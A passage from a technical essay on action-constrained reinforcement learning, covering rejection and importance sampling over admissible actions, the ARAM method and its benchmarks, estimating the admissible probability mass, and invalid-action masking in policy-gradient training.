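where *M* is a constant large enough to keep this ratio at or below 1 everywhere. The mean number of draws is then *M*. If *g* is the policy itself, *M* can be 1/Z and the ratio is 1 for every admissible action, so the rule reduces to the simple check.

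For the limit at −3, a good proposal is a normal distribution centred on −3. The agent rejects draws above −3 and accepts any other draw *a* with probability *e*³⁽ᵃ⁺³⁾, which is 100% at −3 and 55% at −3.2. This takes 8.2 draws on average instead of 741, and the accepted commands have exactly the same distribution. If the agent accepted every draw below −3, it would need two draws on average, but its commands would average −3.80 instead of the correct −3.28.

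The best proposal distribution depends on the target distribution. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) samples from a policy that combines a known safe policy with a newly optimised one, with a parameter β that limits how far the combined policy may depart from the safe one. Drawing proposals from the safe policy tends to be efficient when β is small, because the combined policy then resembles the safe one, but drawing from the optimised policy tends to work better when β is large.

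A good proposal is easy to find for one command with a known limit, but when several commands are coupled and their limits change with the state, the designer would need a new proposal for every state. The agent can learn these proposals instead.

### Training the policy to propose admissible actions

*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) presents ARAM, a method that draws actions from the unconstrained policy and executes the first admissible one. The admissible set can have any shape, as long as it is never empty and a program can check whether an action belongs to it. The main difficulty comes early in training, when the policy is still random and may propose hardly any admissible actions.

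ARAM therefore also trains on the rejected actions. It does so by changing the decision process from which the policy learns:

- If the action is admissible, the environment responds as usual. The agent receives the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and no penalty.
- If the action is inadmissible, the state stays the same. The agent receives no reward and a penalty of *K*.

The robot never executes a rejected action. The modified process defines what the outcome would be, so the program can add the transition to the training data itself. A hundred rejected draws therefore give the agent a hundred training examples about the boundary of the admissible set.

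Rejections would lower the return even without the penalty, because each one counts as a time step and therefore shrinks later rewards by the discount factor. On average, the rejections before an accepted draw multiply the later rewards by

$$\frac{Z}{1-\gamma(1-Z)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.95 when Z is 0.159, but 0.12 when Z is 0.00135. An agent that very rarely proposes an admissible action therefore has a strong incentive to change, and the penalty adds to that incentive.

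### Why the best policies stay the same

Penalties can make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough, as in the example of cutting corners. Hung and colleagues prove that their penalty doesn't change which policies are optimal. They weight the reward by λᵣ and the penalty by λ_c, where the weights add up to 1, and assume that rewards are never negative.

Suppose that an optimal policy in the modified process always chooses a certain inadmissible action in some state. The state doesn't change, so the policy chooses the same action again, and goes on doing so forever. Its total value is

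$$-\lambda_c K(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = -\frac{\lambda_c K}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let the agent take an admissible action once and then return to the old policy. This action earns at least zero. The worst that can follow is an endless series of penalties starting one step later, so the value is at least

$$-\gamma\,\frac{\lambda_c K}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is higher because γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, *K* = 0.1 and λ_c = 0.1, endless rejection has a value of −1, while a single admissible action raises the value to at least −0.99. The policy assumed to be optimal can therefore be improved, which is a contradiction.

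So an optimal policy never chooses an inadmissible action. Policies that choose only admissible actions never incur the penalty, and they produce the same states and rewards as in the original process. The best of these policies is therefore the same in both processes.

The assumption about rewards matters because, if every admissible action earned −1, an agent could do better by proposing inadmissible actions forever and taking the small penalty. Hung and colleagues avoid this by rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In a task that can end early, however, raising every reward by a constant makes it more attractive to keep the episode going.

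The theorem also concerns policies that can choose one exact action in each state. A Gaussian policy can't do this, so a heavy penalty still pushes its centre away from the limit. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that in practice too small a penalty weight barely raises the acceptance rate, while too large a weight makes the policy conservative and lowers its return.

### Learning for all penalty weights at once

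ARAM trains one network for all the weights, so a designer can search for a good weight without training a new policy for each candidate, which would multiply the experience needed. It builds on soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy for high return and gives it a bonus for staying random. The actor network outputs the centre and width of the Gaussian, and the critic network estimates *Q*.

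In the multi-objective version, the critic estimates two values for each action, one for future rewards and one for future penalties. Both networks receive the weights as an additional input, and the training procedure keeps drawing new weights at random. The actor learns to maximise

$$\lambda_r\,Q_{\text{reward}}(s,a) + \lambda_c\,Q_{\text{penalty}}(s,a)$$

plus the bonus for randomness. The same actor can then behave boldly or cautiously, depending on the weights it receives. In their tests, Hung and colleagues set the weights to 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for the penalty. The designer still has to choose the weights for use, but doesn't have to retrain the agent to change them.

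ARAM stores executed and rejected actions in two separate memories. At first, 20% of the training samples come from the rejected actions, and this share shrinks during training. With a single memory, the many early rejections could crowd out the agent's experience of the real task.

To test the multi-objective training, Hung and colleagues compared it with ordinary soft actor-critic at three fixed pairs of weights. On two simulated robots, none of the fixed pairs achieved both a high reward and a high acceptance rate, while ARAM did. Results differed little among the three values of *K* they tried, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

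### How well ARAM worked

The main tests covered eight simulated tasks. In five of them a robot moves under a limit on its joint commands:

- Reacher is an arm with two joints, and the squares of its two torques may add up to at most 0.05.
- Hopper is a one-legged robot with a limit on the power of its three joints. HopperVel is the same robot with a target speed of 3 m/s.
- HalfCheetah runs on two legs, with a limit on the power of its six joints.
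- Ant is a four-legged robot, and the squares of its eight torques may add up to at most 2.

Reacher's torques range from −1 to 1, so uniformly random commands would pass the check only about 4% of the time. The other three tasks involve allocating resources. In NSFnet, the agent sets the rates of nine data flows without overloading any of eight network links. In the two bike-sharing tasks, it distributes 90 bikes over three stations or 150 over five, with each station holding at most 40.

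Most competing methods rely on projection, which usually means solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. DPre+ and SPre+ project the policy's output and penalise it for violating the limits. NFWPO solves several quadratic programs in each training update to steer the policy towards good admissible actions. FlowPG first trains a generative model to turn the policy's output into admissible actions, and projects when that fails. Hung and colleagues added a projection step to FOCOPS, a method for expected-cost constraints.

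They drew 100 actions from each trained policy at every step and counted how many were admissible before any correction. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Task | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFWPO | FlowPG | FOCOPS | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 25% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 87% | 98% |
| Hopper | 97% | 40% | 99% | 98% | 22% | 99% |
| HopperVel | 38% | 60% | 94% | 71% | 32% | 80% |
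| HalfCheetah | 35% | 78% | 97% | 78% | 59% | 78% |
| Ant | 41% | 29% | 99% | 83% | 26% | 100% |
| NSFnet | 0% | 4% | 92% | 98% | 46% | 94% |
| Bikes, 3 stations | 25% | 28% | 73% | 59% | 45% | 72% |
| Bikes, 5 stations | 13% | 31% | 84% | 68% | 16% | 77% |

ARAM's rates are high, but NFWPO's are as high or higher in most tasks, and clearly higher in HalfCheetah and HopperVel. ARAM's HalfCheetah result also varied a lot between training runs, averaging 78% with a spread of 29 percentage points.

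ARAM's clearest advantage is in computation. It solved fewer quadratic programs than the competing methods, mostly by a factor of 100 to 100,000. In the four tasks that Hung and colleagues timed, ARAM took 45 to 64 seconds to choose a million actions, while NFWPO, the fastest competitor in all four, took 67 to 180 seconds. The difference was greatest in HalfCheetah, where ARAM took 57 seconds and NFWPO took 180.

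ARAM also learned faster than the other methods and generally reached higher returns. Its return was about 5,000 versus 3,060 for FOCOPS in Ant, 8,380 versus 6,080 in HalfCheetah, and 13,200 versus 6,800 in NSFnet. The gap was small in the five-station bike task, at −15,100 versus −16,100. FOCOPS is a weak baseline here because it was designed for a different kind of constraint. In a larger version of NSFnet with 20 flows and 30 links, ARAM again had the best return and acceptance rate.

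In all these tests, the program projected any remaining inadmissible action onto the admissible set before executing it. The run times therefore come from a well-trained policy that could fall back on projection, so they don't show how long ARAM would take if it had to keep redrawing in a difficult state.

### States where acceptance stays low

Stolz and colleagues raise their objection about computation time against ARAM in particular, and I think it is valid. Training raises the average acceptance rate but doesn't guarantee a minimum rate in each state. If the rate were 78% in every state, the mean wait would be 1.3 draws. But if Z is 0.97 in 80% of states and 0.001 in the other 20%, the average rate is still 78%, while the mean wait is about 200 draws.

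Long waits are most likely in states the agent has rarely visited. If a gust pushes a drone close to a wall it normally avoids, the policy may still propose commands that were safe a metre further away. Capping the number of proposals keeps the agent within its deadline, but how often it needs its fallback depends on Z in these states. With a cap of 100 and 30,000 decisions in a flight, Z would have to be at least 10% in every state to keep the expected number of fallbacks below one.

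The penalty can also change the agent's route. A Gaussian policy's draws are rejected more often where the admissible set is narrow, so the penalty encourages the agent to stay in states where the set is large. A drone might fly around a building even if flying through a gap would be safe and faster.

### When the admissible set moves at every step

Motors can't change speed instantly, so many robots limit how far each command may differ from the last by requiring |*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁| ≤ δ. The admissible range then moves with every action. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, argue that ARAM needs a relatively stable admissible set during training and can't directly handle such limits. Their experiments did not include ARAM, so they did not test this claim.

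Rejection sampling doesn't require the admissible set to stay the same between decisions, because the check only has to be right for the current one. ARAM's tests also include changing sets, because the power limits in Hopper and HalfCheetah depend on joint speed. But the agent does need the previous command as part of the state, since otherwise it can't know where the admissible range is. The Crazyflie controllers already receive it, and Liao and colleagues add it to the state in their method.

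In practice, the policy may not follow the moving range closely enough. For one motor with δ = 0.1 and a policy with σ = 0.1, 68% of draws are admissible if the policy is centred on the previous command, and the mean wait is 1.5 draws. If the centre is off by 0.3, only 2.3% are admissible and the mean wait is 44 draws. If all four motors are off by that much, the mean wait is almost four million draws.

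For this kind of limit, the designer can avoid the problem by having the policy choose the change in each command rather than the command itself. The admissible range for the change is then always −δ to δ, apart from the motor's own minimum and maximum speed. Liao and colleagues avoid rejection altogether by passing each of the policy's outputs through a smooth function that squeezes it into the range allowed for that joint. Every action is then admissible at the first attempt, because rate limits treat each joint separately. Unlike rejection sampling, their function can't exactly enforce a cap on the total power of all joints, because such a cap couples the commands.

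## How are the remaining admissible actions weighted?

Rejection sampling preserves the policy's relative probabilities among the admissible actions, but the agent often has better information about which to choose. Its estimate of *Q* may be much higher for one admissible action than for another, while the policy, which training changes only gradually, still proposes both equally often.

The most direct method is to execute the admissible candidate with the highest value. The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) does this after predicting the risk of each candidate and discarding those whose risk exceeds a threshold. If none is left, it switches to a fallback rule rather than choosing the most valuable unsafe action. Always choosing the highest-valued candidate favours overestimated actions and stops the agent from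 exploring. A softer method draws an admissible candidate at random, with probability proportional to a weight that grows with its value.

### A target that prefers valuable actions

The target distribution multiplies the truncated policy by a factor that depends on value:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_{C(s)}(a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{W(s)}.$$

*W*(*s*) is the integral of the numerator over all actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The temperature τ sets how strongly an action's value affects its probability. If two admissible actions have the same policy density and their values differ by τ, the better one is *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The distribution approaches the truncated policy when the temperature is very high, and puts nearly all the probability on the most valuable admissible actions when it is close to zero.

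The exponential comes from a trade-off between earning more and staying close to the policy. Suppose we look for the distribution *q* over admissible actions that maximises its average *Q* minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π. Taking the logarithm of the target and substituting it for log π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[Q] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \tau \log W - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

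Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*.

Galashov, Sygnowski and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Weighted Policy Learning and Adaptation*, use this target without the indicator. Their agents start a new task with a behaviour prior, a policy that captures what earlier tasks had in common, and the factor *e*^(*Q*/τ) adapts it to the new task. A suitable temperature τ depends on the scale of the rewards, so they also describe a version in which the designer limits the divergence from the prior and the algorithm adjusts τ to meet that limit. The planner in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* (2025) finds its temperature similarly, with a bisection search in each simulated state.

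### Dividing by the proposal

The agent usually can't draw from the target directly. It draws *N* candidates from a proposal *g* instead and gives each one the importance weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_{C(s)}(a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{g(a)}.$$

To see why this works, take any quantity φ(*a*) that depends on the action, such as the power it draws. Its average under the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi] = \frac{1}{W}\int \varphi(a)\,w(a)\,g(a)\,da = \frac{\mathbb{E}_g[w\,\varphi]}{\mathbb{E}_g[w]},$$

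because *w*(*a*)*g*(*a*) is the numerator of the target, and *W* is its integral.

The density in the denominator must be that of the distribution that produced the candidates. If the candidates come from the policy, then *g* = π and the weight is the indicator times *e*^(*Q*/τ). If they are draws that have already passed the check, their density is π/Z, so every weight contains the same factor Z, which doesn't affect the proportions. But if the program draws candidates uniformly from the whole range of commands, the policy density must stay in the weight. For example, suppose two admissible commands have equal *Q*, but one is at the centre of the policy's bell curve and the other is two standard deviations away. The central one is 7.4 times as likely under the policy, but weighting uniform draws by *e*^(*Q*/τ) alone would give both commands the same weight.

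### Which actions the proposal must cover

The proposal distribution needs positive density wherever the target has it, because weighting cannot correct for actions that are never sampled. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) samples uniformly from the feasible actions by default, partly for this reason.

Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo* that *g* can sometimes cover fewer actions when estimating a single average. If *W* is known, *g* only has to cover actions for which φ is not zero, but if the program has to estimate *W* from the same candidates, *g* must cover the whole target.

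Positive density alone doesn't ensure useful weights. A formula in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) implies that for one-dimensional Gaussians, the weights have infinite variance if the target's variance is at least twice the proposal's. A proposal with σ = 0.1 and a target with σ = 0.15 meet this condition, since 0.15² = 0.0225 is more than 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. A motor's limited range keeps the variance finite, but a command 0.8 away from the common centre would still have a weight of about 35 million. The proposal would rarely draw such a command, but when it did, that command would outweigh all the other candidates.

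Owen describes a safeguard called the defensive mixture. The program draws, say, a tenth of its candidates from the policy and the rest from any proposal that seems promising, and uses the density of the mixture as *g*. Since *g* is at least a tenth of π, the ratio π/*g* never exceeds 10.

### Six candidates

The program rarely knows *W*, so it divides each weight by the sum of all the weights:

$$\bar w_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}.$$

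These self-normalised weights add up to one, and any constant factor cancels. The agent then samples one candidate *i* with probability $\bar w_i$ and executes it. This procedure is called sampling-importance-resampling.

Suppose the policy proposes six commands for a drone, and the fourth and sixth are inadmissible:

| Candidate | *Q*/τ | *e*^(*Q*/τ) | Indicator | Normalised weight | Normalised weight without the indicator |
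|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

The indicator excludes two of the candidate commands, including the most valuable one. Without the indicator, the drone would execute the most valuable command more than half the time, and one or the other of the two excluded commands 66% of the time. With the indicator, that 66% goes to the admissible commands, and the ratios between their weights stay the same.

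### What a correct indicator guarantees

Errors in *Q*, a badly chosen temperature or a mistake in the proposal density distort the agent's preferences among admissible actions, but they cannot make it select an excluded action, because that action's weight is zero. Suppose the estimates of *Q* for candidates 1 and 3 are swapped. The drone will then execute candidate 3 in 58% of cases and candidate 1 in 8%. It will fly worse, but every command it executes will still be admissible.

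This guarantee requires at least one candidate to pass. If all of them fail, the weights sum to zero and the program needs a fallback action, as it does when capped rejection sampling runs out of draws. With six candidates from the policy, this happens in 0.14% of decisions if Z is two thirds, but in 53% if Z is 0.1.

Programmers often add a small constant to every weight so that the sum is never zero, but this can also break the guarantee. If all six candidates are inadmissible, each then has a one in six chance of selection. Programmers also commonly subtract the largest *Q*/τ from all the values before taking exponentials, to avoid numbers too large for the computer to represent. The program should take that maximum over the admissible candidates only. If a forbidden candidate's *Q*/τ is 800 higher than all the others, subtracting it rounds every admissible weight to zero, and the agent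 uses its fallback even though it had good candidates.

If the indicator is wrong, weighting by value makes the error worse. Suppose it admits candidate 6 by mistake. The drone would execute this command 20% of the time with equal weights, but 61% of the time with value weights, because candidate 6's weight of 20.09 is 61% of the new total. Raising the temperature reduces this effect, but the agent then also benefits less from *Q*.

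### How many candidates really count

The normalised weights in the table are uneven, so the four admissible candidates provide less information than four equally weighted ones would. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar w_i^2}.$$

Owen derives the effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ from the variance of a weighted average. If the values are independent and each has variance σ², an ordinary average of *n* values has variance σ²/*n*. The weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i \bar w_i^2$, the same as an ordinary average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ values. He notes that this derivation treats the weights as fixed, whereas in importance sampling the weights and the values depend on the same random draws.

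For the six candidates, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2.5. Doubling the temperature raises it to 3.5 and reduces the first candidate's share from 58% to 41%. Halving the temperature instead lowers $N_{\text{eff}}$ to 1.4 and raises that share to 83%.

A small effective sample size therefore has two causes, which the formula of Sanz-Alonso and Wang helps to separate. They show that $N_{\text{eff}}$ is approximately *N*/ρ, where

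$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}_g[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}_g[w]^2}.$$

If the policy is the proposal and the weight is only the indicator, both averages equal Z, so ρ = 1/Z and the effective sample size is about *N*Z. Value weights reduce it further. In the example, the indicator reduces it from six to four, and the differences in value reduce it to 2.5. Drawing more candidates offsets both reductions, but raising the temperature offsets only the one caused by differences in value. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that the number of samples needed typically grows exponentially with the divergence between target and proposal.

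A low $N_{\text{eff}}$ is a useful warning that a few samples carry most of the weight. In one example, Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks, planned for 15 days, takes more than 70. Only two of 10,000 ordinary simulations ran that long. Making every task four times as long on average produced many late projects, but the effective sample size was only 4.9, and a single simulation carried 43% of the weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, this gave an effective sample size of about 7,470 and a probability of 0.0032%.

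A high $N_{\text{eff}}$ is less informative, because the program computes it only from the candidates it drew. Suppose 1% of the policy's draws fall in a narrow range of excellent, admissible commands, where *Q*/τ is 7 higher than everywhere else. Their weights are about 1,100 times as large, so the target puts 92% of its probability there. But in 82% of cases, none of the 20 candidates falls in that range. All 20 weights are then equal and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 20, its maximum, although the agent is choosing among commands that should have only 8% of the probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn of the same problem with the variance computed from the sample, which they call inherently unreliable for deciding whether an estimate has converged.

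### Why resampling is only approximate

*The Importance Markov Chain* (2022) stresses that importance sampling alone does not produce a draw from the target, unlike rejection sampling. Resampling one candidate produces a draw whose distribution is close to the target but not equal to it. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods, a survey with some frequent misunderstandings* (2020) makes the same point.

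A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose all the commands are admissible, and half of the policy's draws are brisk manoeuvres with weight 3 while the other half are gentle ones with weight 1. The agent should choose a brisk manoeuvre in 75% of cases. With only one candidate, the normalised weight is always 1, so the agent executes whatever the policy proposed and is brisk in 50% of cases. With two candidates, both are brisk a quarter of the time, and half of the time there is one of each, in which case the brisk one wins with probability 0.75. This gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%. Larger pools come closer:

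| Candidates | Probability of a brisk manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 73.0% |
| 100 | 74.8% |
| Target | 75% |

With too few candidates, the agent stays too close to its proposal, so Galashov and colleagues claim exactness only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. They also train the prior to make the weighted actions more likely, so that later pools contain more good candidates.

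The same bias affects any average that the program computes with self-normalised weights, because the program divides by an estimate of *W* rather than by *W* itself. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) explains this for a controller that uses such averages to choose its commands. Sanz-Alonso and Wang give an upper limit of 4ρ/*N* on the bias if φ lies between −1 and 1. Here, with ρ = 1.25 and ten candidates, the limit is 50 percentage points, while the actual bias is two.

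When estimating an average, the bias usually matters less than the random scatter. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), which applies the method to errors in quantum computers, notes that the bias shrinks as 1/*N* but the standard deviation only as 1/√*N*. With 100 candidates, the estimated share of brisk manoeuvres is off by 0.2 percentage points on average, but varies by almost four points from one pool to the next. The bias matters more when choosing actions, because the agent draws a new pool for every decision, so the scatter averages out over a flight while the bias remains.

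Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, reduce the bias by repeating the selection. The program puts the chosen candidate into a new pool with *N* − 1 fresh ones, weights them all and chooses again. If ω is the largest possible weight divided by the average weight, each round multiplies the limit on the error by

$$\frac{2\omega - 1}{2\omega + N - 2}.$$

For the brisk and gentle manoeuvres, ω is 1.5, so with pools of ten this factor is 2/11. After five rounds, which take 45 fresh candidates, the probability of a brisk manoeuvre is within 0.02 percentage points of the target. A single pool of 46 would still be off by about 0.4 points. The result holds for any starting action, so a designer could start with a fallback known to be admissible. The pool would then always contain an admissible candidate, but if all the fresh candidates were inadmissible in every round, the agent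 would execute the fallback.

### When rejection and importance sampling coincide

If the candidates come from the policy and the agent has no preference among admissible actions, the weight is just the indicator. Let *m* be the number of candidates that pass. The self-normalised average is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_{C(s)}(a_i)\,\varphi(a_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}_{C(s)}(a_i)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{accepted } a_i}\varphi(a_i),$$

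which is the plain average over the accepted draws. The effective sample size is *m*. Resampling picks one of the accepted draws at random, and each of them follows the truncated policy exactly. There is no bias except when nothing passes, which has probability (1 − Z)ᴺ, the same as for rejection sampling with a cap of *N* draws. The two methods differ only in when they stop. Rejection sampling ends at the first success, while importance sampling always checks all *N* candidates.

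Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use this kind of weight with a learned indicator. They keep the policy's density where a safety critic estimates that the risk of failure is below a threshold and set it to zero elsewhere. They train the critic in a practice environment where failures do no harm, using only data from the filtered policy, so that data from reckless earlier policies doesn't make it overestimate the risk of safe actions. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a five-fingered hand, their agents had substantially fewer accidents while learning a new task than agents using earlier methods.

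The equivalence no longer holds when admissible candidates have different weights, either because the weights depend on *Q* or because the proposal distribution differs from the policy. For the six candidates, the unweighted average of *Q*/τ over the four accepted draws is 0.88, while the weighted average is 1.44.

Rejection sampling can still sample from a value-weighted target, but it needs an upper limit on the weights. If the designer knows that *Q*/τ never exceeds 3, the agent can accept an admissible candidate with probability $e^{Q/\tau - 3}$, which is 37% for candidate 1 and 5% for candidate 3. If the six candidates are typical, the agent needs about nine draws per action, compared with 1.5 when it only checks admissibility. A limit of 6 would also be correct, but would require 20 times as many draws as a limit of 3. If the limit is too low, the agent accepts the best actions too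 rarely, and the program runs without any sign of the error.

Some targets have such a limit built in. In *Conformal Policy Control*, the combined policy's density is proportional to the smaller of the optimised policy's density and β times the safe policy's density, so its ratio to the safe policy never exceeds β. When a neural network estimates *Q*, the designer rarely has a reliable limit. Owen sees the strongest case for self-normalised importance sampling when the ratio has no bound and the target's constant is unknown.

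Importance sampling also takes a predictable amount of time, because the number of candidates is fixed. A drone with 20 milliseconds per decision and a good estimate of *Q* will often do better by weighting a pool of candidates than by rejection sampling. When the truncated policy is the target, however, weighting offers no advantage, and the agent can stop at the first admissible draw.

### Estimating the admissible mass

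Choosing an action doesn't require Z, since it cancels. But Z is part of the truncated policy's density, which many training methods use, so the program may have to estimate Z.

The simplest estimate is the fraction of policy draws that pass the check. It needs nothing beyond the policy and the indicator. With *N* draws, its standard deviation relative to Z is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-Z}{N Z}}.$$

Estimating Z with a relative error of 10% takes about 100(1 − Z)/Z draws, which is 19 for Z = 0.84 but about 74,000 for Z = 0.00135. With far fewer draws, the most likely estimate is zero, and the truncated density then cannot be computed.

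Suttle and colleagues draw *M* actions *u*ᵢ uniformly from the admissible set instead, and multiply the average policy density by the volume of the set:

$$\hat Z = \mathrm{vol}(C(s))\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi(u_i \mid s).$$

Every draw now contributes to the estimate, even if the policy rarely proposes an admissible action. The estimate varies little if the policy's density is nearly constant across the admissible set, and a lot if the density is concentrated in a small part of it.

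The two methods therefore do well in opposite situations. For a single motor with commands between −1 and 1 and a policy centred on 0.2, the approximate number of draws for a relative error of 10% is:

| Policy's σ | Admissible commands | Z | Fraction of policy draws | Average density over uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 to 0.3 | 0.84 | 19 | 380 |
| 0.01 | −1 to 0.3 | practically 1 | 1 | 3,600 |
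| 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.00066 | 151,000 | 4 |

In the last row, the admissible range is narrow and far from the policy's centre. Uniform draws all land in this range, where the policy's density varies by less than a factor of two. In the second row, the policy is so narrow that most uniform draws land where its density is almost zero.

Suttle and colleagues' estimate needs uniform draws from C(*s*) and the volume of C(*s*). Both are easy to get if each command has its own lower and upper limit. When the commands are coupled, as under a cap on total power, the volume usually has no simple formula. The program could estimate it by drawing uniformly from the full range of commands and counting how many are admissible, but that brings back the problem of few draws being accepted if the admissible set is small.

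Stolz and colleagues avoid random draws altogether when the admissible set is convex. For a diagonal Gaussian and a box, a set with separate limits for each command, Z is a product of areas under bell curves, which a program can look up. They compute Z for the largest box that fits inside the admissible set and for the smallest box that contains it. The true Z must lie between these two values. Their combined estimate for *d* commands is

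$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{2^d}\Big) Z_{\text{inner}} + \frac{1}{2^d}\, Z_{\text{outer}}.$$

For two motors whose commands must add up to at least zero, and a policy centred on zero with σ = 0.3 for each, the true Z is almost exactly 0.5. The inner box, from 0 to 1 for both motors, gives 0.25, the outer box, which covers the full range, gives nearly 1, and the combined estimate is 0.44. In tests on 6,000 random cases with two to six commands, the combined estimate had a lower median error than either box alone for every number of commands. Unlike estimates from random draws, it doesn't change from one run to the next, but more computing time won't bring it closer to the true value.

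## What does filtering do to learning?

The admissible mass Z cancels when the agent chooses an action, but it matters again when the agent learns from the result. Many training methods use policy gradients. After each action, the program computes the score, ∇log π(*a* | *s*), which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ to make that action more likely. It multiplies the score by the advantage *A*(*s*, *a*), the amount by which the action's expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state, and takes a small step along the result. Averaged over many actions, these steps follow the gradient of the expected return, apart from a constant factor:

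$$\nabla J \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)\big].$$

With a filter in place, the executed actions follow the truncated policy, so the formula needs the score of the truncated policy. A practitioner can easily use the unconstrained policy's score instead, either by mistake or deliberately because the truncated policy's score is hard to compute.

### Masking a list of actions

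When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, a neural network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and gives each action a probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit. Masking replaces the logits of excluded actions with a large negative number, such as −100 million, so their probabilities become practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) examines whether an agent can learn correctly from these altered probabilities.

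In their example, four actions have equal logits, and the agent takes the first one and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient with respect to the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the mask excludes the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the update doesn't change the excluded action's logit.

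The gradient computed from the masked probabilities is the true gradient of the masked policy's expected return. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, and the policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy.

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had to send a worker to harvest resources and bring them back to base. For each command it first had to pick a square containing a unit it could control, and usually only two squares did. They compared masking with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. They also tried "naive" masking, which samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. The results are averages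 over four training runs of 500,000 steps:

| Map | Squares with a usable unit | Return, masking | Return, best penalty | Return, naive masking | Training needed, masking | Training needed, naive masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 59.6 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 11% | 14% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 | 40 | 11% | 31% |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 40 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 18% | 49% |

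"Training needed" is the share of the run that passed before the average return reached 40. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there a penalty of 1 led to a return of zero because the agent stopped exploring. On the 10 × 10 map, the masked agent found its first reward after about 250 steps, while the penalised agents took 8,000 to 17,000. The mask covered only the choice of units, so the masked agent could still issue some invalid commands, such as harvesting in the wrong direction.

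Naive masking is the discrete version of ignoring Z. It performed surprisingly well, and on the smallest map its agent learned to cross to the other side of the map for extra resources. But it needed far more training on the larger maps. Its policy also changed much more abruptly between updates than under any other method, and Huang and Ontañón warn that such abrupt changes could hurt performance in harder tasks.

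### Learning without the mask, and flying without it

Wasted attempts are one reason unmasked agents learn slowly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another. Suppose a game character walks along a corridor towards a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so every update there makes it less likely. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so these updates also make "descend" less likely at the staircase, which the character has not reached yet.

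They prove a bound for a network whose last layer is linear and whose features stay fixed. If there are *n* actions, all equally likely at first, the probability of the useful action *a* at the unvisited state *s*\* after *T* updates satisfies

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

*K* is the total suppression from all updates. It keeps growing as long as the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly, and as long as descending in the corridor is worse than some valid action.

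In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, an agent trained without an action mask started with a 2.3% probability of descending at a staircase. That probability fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million, though the agent eventually recovered. With the largest network, the final return was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked agent was slightly ahead. Training without a mask therefore mainly slowed learning.

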